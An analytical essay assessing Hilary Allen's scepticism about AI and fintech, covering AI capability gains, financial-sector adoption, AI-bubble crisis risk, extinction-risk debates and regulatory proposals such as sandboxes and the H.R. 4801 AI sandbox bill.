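Allen was wrong about AI hitting a wall. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Some of that improvement had already happened when Allen spoke.

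Recent results in mathematics are even harder to reconcile with her view. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirmed that a computer had checked every step. A month earlier OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. These systems can evidently produce long, correct arguments even if they don't reason as people do or understand what accuracy is, so "no reasoning" is a bad guide to what LLMs can do.

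These results don't show that a bank can trust an LLM to answer its customers. A proof checker rejects every faulty step, so a mathematician can let an AI fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. Banks have no similar tool to detect when a summary of a customer's complaint leaves out the important part. The exam score also can't be used as an error rate for bank work, since most bank work is much easier than the exam, and mistakes in it can cost people money.

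Allen has a better argument about the cost of checking. If a bank needs skilled people to review everything an LLM writes, it may save very little. She thinks it is often easier to write a document correctly yourself than to find the mistakes in someone else's. She also fears that young lawyers who rely on AI from the start will never learn to spot its errors. This argument could hold even if AI progress doesn't stall, but it depends on how often the models make mistakes, how much those mistakes cost and how easily someone can catch them. The models' error rate has been falling quickly.

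Allen cites an Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which was against the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. The example is weaker than it looks because the chatbot was probably not an LLM of the kind she criticises. The conversation took place in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The case is still a useful warning to banks, because the tribunal held the company responsible for what its chatbot told people.

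### How much do financial firms use AI?

In her article, which covers developments up to October 2024, Allen says most AI in financial services still used older kinds of machine learning. Firms were interested in using LLMs to run chatbots, summarise reports and check for money laundering. In November 2025 she was more dismissive, writing in the collection with Admati and colleagues that generative AI had "intractable accuracy problems" and "limited demonstrable productivity gains", even though the industry was heavily subsidising its use.

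Adoption is now broad, if often shallow. More than 80% of financial firms are adopting AI to some degree and 52% are experimenting with agents, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). "To some degree" could cover anything from a trial to a system the whole firm depends on. So far, AI has made firms more efficient but has changed little about what they sell. Software engineering is the most mature use, which makes sense because programmers can test code before relying on it. Software engineering is also a main route for cyber risk, and 48% of respondents named hostile uses of AI as a top concern.

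Studies of programmers give Allen some support on productivity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They met the target, and the share of changes that the firm later had to undo didn't rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). The tools help people produce more code, but much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers. Neither study was about banks in particular, where reviews and legal approvals could absorb even more of the gain.

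### The crisis warning

Near the end of the February interview, Allen said, "I think we're on the brink of a crisis." When Ritholtz asked how soon, she said she would never put a timeframe on it, but that the warning signs were "flashing red" while the government was dismantling regulation. A forecast without a date is nearly impossible to prove wrong, so it is more useful to look at how she thinks a crisis would happen.

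Allen had explained this a few months earlier in *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* (2025). She accepts that many share bubbles since the Second World War have burst without causing a financial crisis. The exceptions tend to involve borrowed money. When investors who own shares outright lose money, the loss usually stops with them. Investors who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell quickly to satisfy lenders, which pushes prices down further and may force other borrowers to sell too.

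If a hedge fund invests $10 million of its own money and $40 million of loans in technology shares, and the shares fall by 12%, its holdings will be worth $44 million and its own stake will shrink to $4 million. If its lenders insist on the original ratio, in which the fund's own money covers a fifth of its holdings, it will have to sell $24 million of shares and keep only $20 million. A fall of more than 20% would wipe out the fund's stake and leave the lenders with losses. An investor with $50 million of shares and no debt would also lose $6 million in the 12% fall, but wouldn't have to sell anything.

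Allen points to a commentary that put hedge fund borrowing at a record $6.2 trillion in March 2025, up more than 25% in a year. Banks had also lent $1.7 trillion to other financial firms, about 13% of all their loans, and some of those firms finance data centres. She suggests that crypto would fall along with AI shares, and that stablecoin issuers facing a run might pull their deposits out of banks or sell off government debt. But she concedes that the financial system "may well weather" the end of the bubble, particularly if it deflates slowly.

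The first part of this story has begun, with a fall in technology shares. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, and another drop on 4 December left the Nasdaq slightly below its level a month earlier.

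That fall hurts shareholders, but it is not a financial crisis, in which lenders fail or stop lending and businesses unrelated to AI can't get credit. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, yet the United States had a fairly mild recession and no general banking crisis. Forced sales by indebted funds and losses at the banks that lend to them would be evidence that Allen is right.

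Her co-contributors in November 2025 disagreed about how close a crisis was. The economist Jayati Ghosh thought it was "not if, but when". Simon Johnson and Corey Klemmer, who were worried about private investment funds that make loans, wrote "We are not there yet." According to Crosman (2026), in *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*, the Bank for International Settlements has since compared the AI boom with the rushes to invest in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s. The European Central Bank also sees parallels with the periods before the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis, according to Lachman (2026), in *Ignore the European Central Bank’s AI Warning at Your Peril*.

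The railway comparison also shows that whether a technology works is a separate question from whether its investors make money. Allen tends to conflate the two. Railways worked and changed Britain enormously, yet many people who invested in them in the 1840s lost their money. AI could likewise keep improving while its investors turn out to have paid too much. Her warning of a crisis could therefore still prove right, even though she was wrong about AI hitting a wall. She had imagined, however, that evidence of AI's limitations would help bring prices down.

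### Warnings about extinction

Allen is also suspicious of warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and many others signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Allen writes that such talk "may be self-serving" if its purpose is to distract lawmakers from present harms, such as scams and discrimination, and persuade them to leave the extinction risk to private companies. She adds that critics can inadvertently advertise a product by attacking it for being too powerful.

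This motive can't explain the concern in general, though some companies may well have had it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, signed the same statement after leaving Google to speak freely. At a lecture event in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Hinton isn't selling an AI product. Interests within the industry also differ. Andreessen Horowitz has invested heavily in AI, yet Marc Andreessen opposes talk of existential risk.

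For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested directly whether these warnings distract people, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the participants were members of the public, and Allen is mainly worried about lawmakers, who have limited time and hear from lobbyists every day.

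## What does Allen want done, and what have lawmakers done?

Allen's proposals range from a change of attitude among regulators to a stronger welfare state. When the last chapter, "Let's Get Skeptical", went online, she wrote that it covered subsidies the public can take away from Silicon Valley, ways to laugh at the industry, and "a plan to actually fix finance". Regulators could make some of these changes with their existing powers, but the rest would need new laws, and Congress has mostly been considering bills that would loosen the rules.

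### Sceptical regulators

Allen wants regulators to adopt "contextually informed skepticism", which means judging new products in light of how finance has gone wrong before. A regulator looking at a new lending app, for example, would start with the history of payday loans. Allen does not ask firms to prove a product is free of risk before they sell it. She accepts that her approach would stop some innovation.

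Michael Hsu, acting head of the agency that supervises national banks until early 2025, distinguished between "accommodating" a technology by adjusting the rules to fit it and "taming" it by making it meet the rules. Allen prefers taming. She told Ritholtz that the story told about an innovation is often what makes it new. She thinks crypto markets resemble the unregulated share markets of the 1920s, whose crash led Congress to pass the securities laws.

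Regulators often express this idea as "same activity, same risk, same rules". If an app lends money, lending law should apply to it, whatever software it uses. Allen thinks this is a good starting point, but regulators can still go wrong if they accept the industry's description of the activity or assume that the technology adds no risks.

Suppose a bank and a stablecoin issuer each move $1,000 for a customer. Under the slogan, both should check the customer's identity and hold safe assets. If the bank's payment system breaks, its supervisor can order the bank to fix it. The stablecoin moves on a public blockchain, whose developers may have no obligation to the issuer, so the issuer could follow all the same rules as the bank and still be unable to make payments if the blockchain failed. Regulators would need another rule, perhaps one limiting which blockchains an issuer may use.

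Someone at the agency has to understand the software to spot this kind of problem. Financial regulators mostly employ lawyers, economists and accountants, who may have to ask the industry how its products work. Allen wants regulators to hire more technologists, and thinks technologists' expertise helped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) resist the industry's claims. She admits that government agencies struggle to recruit them.

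Allen likes the Washington saying "personnel is policy", but it also points to a weakness in her proposal, because scepticism that depends on who runs an agency may not outlast the next election. She praised the three federal banking agencies for warning banks about the risks of crypto in January 2023, but all three withdrew the warning in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. The CFPB also decided in 2024 to supervise large payment apps, and Congress overturned the decision within months.

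### Withdrawing the subsidies

Only Congress can end the favourable tax treatment of carried interest, but the Labor Department could tighten the rules on private pension money on its own. Limited liability comes mainly from state law. Allen suggests that venture capitalists would be less likely to encourage law-breaking if they had to pay for it. But changing limited liability would be far more radical than ending a tax break, and could deter pension funds and other investors who have no say in how a start-up behaves.

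The carried interest provision that Senator Kyrsten Sinema blocked in 2022 would mainly have made managers wait longer for the lower tax rate, generally five years instead of three. Allen overstates its effect when she says it would have closed the loophole. Many venture funds keep their stakes for five years anyway. In early 2025, Trump asked Congress to end the tax break, but the large tax law he signed that July left it unchanged.

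The government has moved further away from what Allen wants on retirement savings. In August 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Labor Department to reconsider its guidance so that 401(k) accounts could more easily hold private investments and crypto.

Supporters say ordinary savers should have access to investments that pension funds and rich people already use. The main drawbacks are that private funds are expensive and hard to sell. A typical 2% fee on $10,000 is $200 a year, plus a share of any profit, while a cheap index fund might charge $5. Under the order, employers still decide whether to offer venture funds in their plans, and workers can sue them over imprudent choices.

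### Bans and a stronger safety net

Allen would ban some products outright, as some states have in effect done with payday lending. But such a ban doesn't give people the money they were trying to borrow, as the Connecticut survey of former wage-advance users showed. Allen thinks existing securities law already makes most token sales illegal, so much of crypto would not need a new ban.

Allen told Ritholtz that people in this position need public safety nets, a higher minimum wage and higher social security benefits. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. An extra $1 an hour would give someone working 40 hours a week another $80 every two weeks, before tax. That is more than the $60 fee on the $400 payday loan in the earlier example, but it would take ten weeks to reach $400. Higher social security benefits would help most users of wage-advance apps less, because the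 programme mainly pays retired and disabled people.

Allen is unimpressed by the new $1,000 investment accounts for newborns, which some billionaires have offered to top up. She said families were losing health insurance subsidies at the same time, and that nobody's livelihood should depend on "the whims of billionaire largesse".

Allen supports some public technology. In her law review article, she praises the ECASH Act, a 2022 bill that Congress never passed. It would have required the Treasury to develop an electronic dollar that people could spend much like cash, including anonymously for small purchases.

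Public alternatives to fintech can take years to launch. The Federal Reserve announced an instant payment system in 2019 but didn't launch it until 2023, when tens of millions of Americans were already using private payment apps. But a government can compete with fintech if it builds something people want. Brazil's central bank launched its own instant payment system, Pix, in 2020, and most Brazilian adults now use it.

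### The abundance dispute

In their book *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that well-meant rules and procedures have made it too hard to build homes, railways and clean energy in the United States. Allen agrees that the country needs more housing, but she distrusts the wider abundance movement because its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and others in Silicon Valley. She thinks the movement makes the deregulation these funders want look more benign. She also asks who will decide what the country should have more of.

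The funding is a good reason to look closely at what the movement proposes for finance, but it doesn't show that Klein and Thompson are wrong about housing. A person can want both faster planning permission and strict lending laws. Klein and Thompson answer the charge of deregulation by saying that many of the rules they want to loosen bind the government itself. Allen has reason to care about this too, since her programme depends on public agencies that can carry it out.

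### Ridicule

In her article, Allen takes up Evgeny Morozov's suggestion that we can't eliminate techno-solutionism but can ridicule it. She thinks its stories gain power when people repeat them without challenge. She told Ritholtz that she wanted to make criticism of technology feel normal, because most people don't like to be the only doubter in the room. Journalists and teachers could help, although the industry spends heavily on media and education.

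Ridicule takes little effort and requires nobody's permission, but it has to be accurate. Jokes about AI mistakes date quickly, and in 2025 Allen was still mentioning a model that couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

Public scepticism may also achieve less than Allen hopes. Her article cites a study that found calls to regulate big technology companies and criticism of their influence were already prominent in public discussion between 2010 and 2020. The crypto industry still got much of what it wanted from Congress in 2025.

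### The argument over sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator temporarily waives or relaxes some rules so that firms can test new products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one for fintech in 2015, and more than 50 countries have followed. If the regulator accepts a firm's application, they agree on limits and safeguards for the test. The firm then sells to a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches and gives advice. When the test ends, the firm should comply with all the ordinary rules.

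Supporters say this gets useful products to market sooner and lets regulators learn about them before they spread. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe has argued that a sandbox can adapt to AI much faster than a statute can. He points out that the European Union first proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed. In their law review article *The Sandbox Paradox*, Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell also emphasise fast learning, but warn that a sandbox can privilege the chosen firms over their competitors.

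Allen used to be more open to regulatory sandboxes. Allen (2019) said in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that it was too soon to tell whether their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. In case Congress went ahead, she proposed that a committee of regulators choose the firms and that the scheme expire unless Congress renewed it. The committee's decisions would also have overridden enforcement by state regulators, which is awkward now that she criticises federal agencies for trying to do the same. Allen (2019) also wrote in *Sandbox Boundaries* that giving up some consumer protection might be justifiable if regulators learned enough in return.

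Allen had come to doubt sandboxes by the time of a second article, *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025). She argues that because firms choose to apply, regulators learn nothing about firms that already obey the law or firms that deny it covers them. A regulator that has picked a firm also wants it to succeed, and may become its "cheerleader". Regulators can learn about technology without waiving any rules, by running offices that meet start-ups and answer their questions. A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre found that these offices could often achieve similar results for less money. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had badly underestimated what a sandbox would cost them.

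Her most worrying example is from Canada, where the legal scholar Doug Sarro studied crypto trading platforms in sandboxes run by securities regulators. When the tests ended, the platforms still couldn't comply with the ordinary rules. Regulators could have shut them down, but by then the platforms had customers and employees, so regulators let the special treatment continue.

The best evidence for sandboxes comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who found that Britain's sandbox helped young firms raise money and innovate. As Allen points out, the economists cautioned that this doesn't prove the sandbox is good for the public. Investors may just have treated admission as an endorsement.

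Sandboxes have been less popular with firms in some other places. Arizona started the first American state sandbox for fintech in 2018, according to *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, from the pro-market think tank CEI. When Allen checked, the sandbox had one current participant and thirteen past ones. An international scheme for testing products in several countries at once received 38 applications, but only two firms reached a live test.

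These numbers suggest that some sandboxes are a waste of effort, but they don't show that sandboxes are dangerous. A scheme with fourteen firms can't do much harm. Allen's evidence of harm comes mainly from Canadian crypto, where the firms could not have operated under the ordinary rules. A sandbox seems much safer for a firm that could eventually comply with those rules but needs time or advice to do so.

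### The AI sandbox bill

Congress has been considering a sandbox for AI in finance. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act (H.R. 4801) would set up "AI Innovation Labs" at the federal financial regulators. According to the law firm Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025), the version introduced in July 2025 would let a firm apply to run an AI test project without the threat of enforcement action. The firm would have to name the laws or regulations it wanted the agency to waive or modify, and propose another way of complying.

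For example, a lender might ask to be excused from giving rejected applicants specific reasons, and offer to test its model for racial bias every month instead. The tests could catch a pattern that no single applicant would notice. But an applicant turned down because of a mistake in their records would have a harder time discovering the mistake.

Sixty-four civil rights, consumer, labour and other groups wrote to the House Financial Services Committee in December 2025 to oppose the bill. They objected that firms could seek waivers from civil rights and investor protection laws with little accountability, as NCLC reported in *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination, consumer harm* (2025). Supporters say firms need to be able to test AI without immediate fear of enforcement.

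The committee advanced the bill on 13 May 2026, as Mass Insider (2026) reported. It sent an amended version to the full House on 24 June, according to the official record of the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026). Like the CLARITY Act, the bill will expire with this Congress unless it becomes law. One of its four original House sponsors, Bryan Steil, has lost his seat, and another, French Hill, will lose the committee chair when Democrats take control of the House. The other two, Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer, are Democrats, so the idea could survive the change of majority.

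Allen's 2025 article makes a good argument against this use of a sandbox. She cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who think sandboxes work best in closed or over-regulated industries where little is changing. AI companies, by contrast, have plenty of money and new ideas.

### Lost innovation and protected banks

Critics could fairly say that Allen's approach would stop useful products along with harmful ones, and that nobody would know what they had missed. She replies that innovation doesn't need perfect legal certainty. Her example is the limited liability company, which became the most popular legal form for new American businesses even though regulators never clearly defined when a stake in one counts as a security. The comparison is weak because most of these companies never sell stakes to the public. A crypto exchange can't ignore the same question, since the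 answer may decide whether its business is legal.

Strict rules can also protect big banks from competition. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a bank with 10 million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while a start-up with 50,000 customers pays $100. In 2019, Allen listed helping new firms compete with the largest institutions among the possible benefits of a sandbox. She now prefers lighter licences for smaller or less risky businesses, as long as every such firm can get one. That would reduce the start-up's costs without requiring a regulator to choose which firms to help.

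The Cato Institute's reviewer thought that *Driverless Finance* put too much faith in past government interventions. Allen had written that deposit insurance largely eliminated bank runs after 1933, and the reviewer listed five large insured institutions that suffered runs in 2007 and 2008. The correction is useful, but it does little to support the case for payment apps that hold customers' money without insurance.

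### After the 2026 elections

Allen told Ritholtz that people in Congress had privately admitted voting for crypto laws only because they feared the industry would target them. The industry's poor results in November should have weakened that fear. Democratic control of both houses will also make it easier to block bills that Allen opposes, or to demand stricter terms.

Passing the laws Allen wants will be much harder. Trump can veto any bill. He also appoints the heads of the financial regulators, so Congress can question them at hearings but can't make them sceptical. A higher federal minimum wage would normally need 60 votes in the Senate as well as his signature. States have more freedom to act, and about thirty already set a minimum wage above the federal one.

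Ending the carried interest tax break may be the most realistic of her larger proposals. Congress can change taxes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, Trump has said he wants to end the break, and Sinema has left office. Fund managers have lobbied successfully for years to keep it, and they will lobby again.

Allen's account of the last crisis suggests that timing matters as much as who wins elections. She told Ritholtz that Barack Obama's administration had one chance to do something big and used it on health care. By the time Congress passed its main financial reform law in 2010, the banks had recovered enough to argue for weaker rules. If she is right, her more ambitious proposals may have to wait for another crisis, and supporters would need to have the bills ready beforehand.
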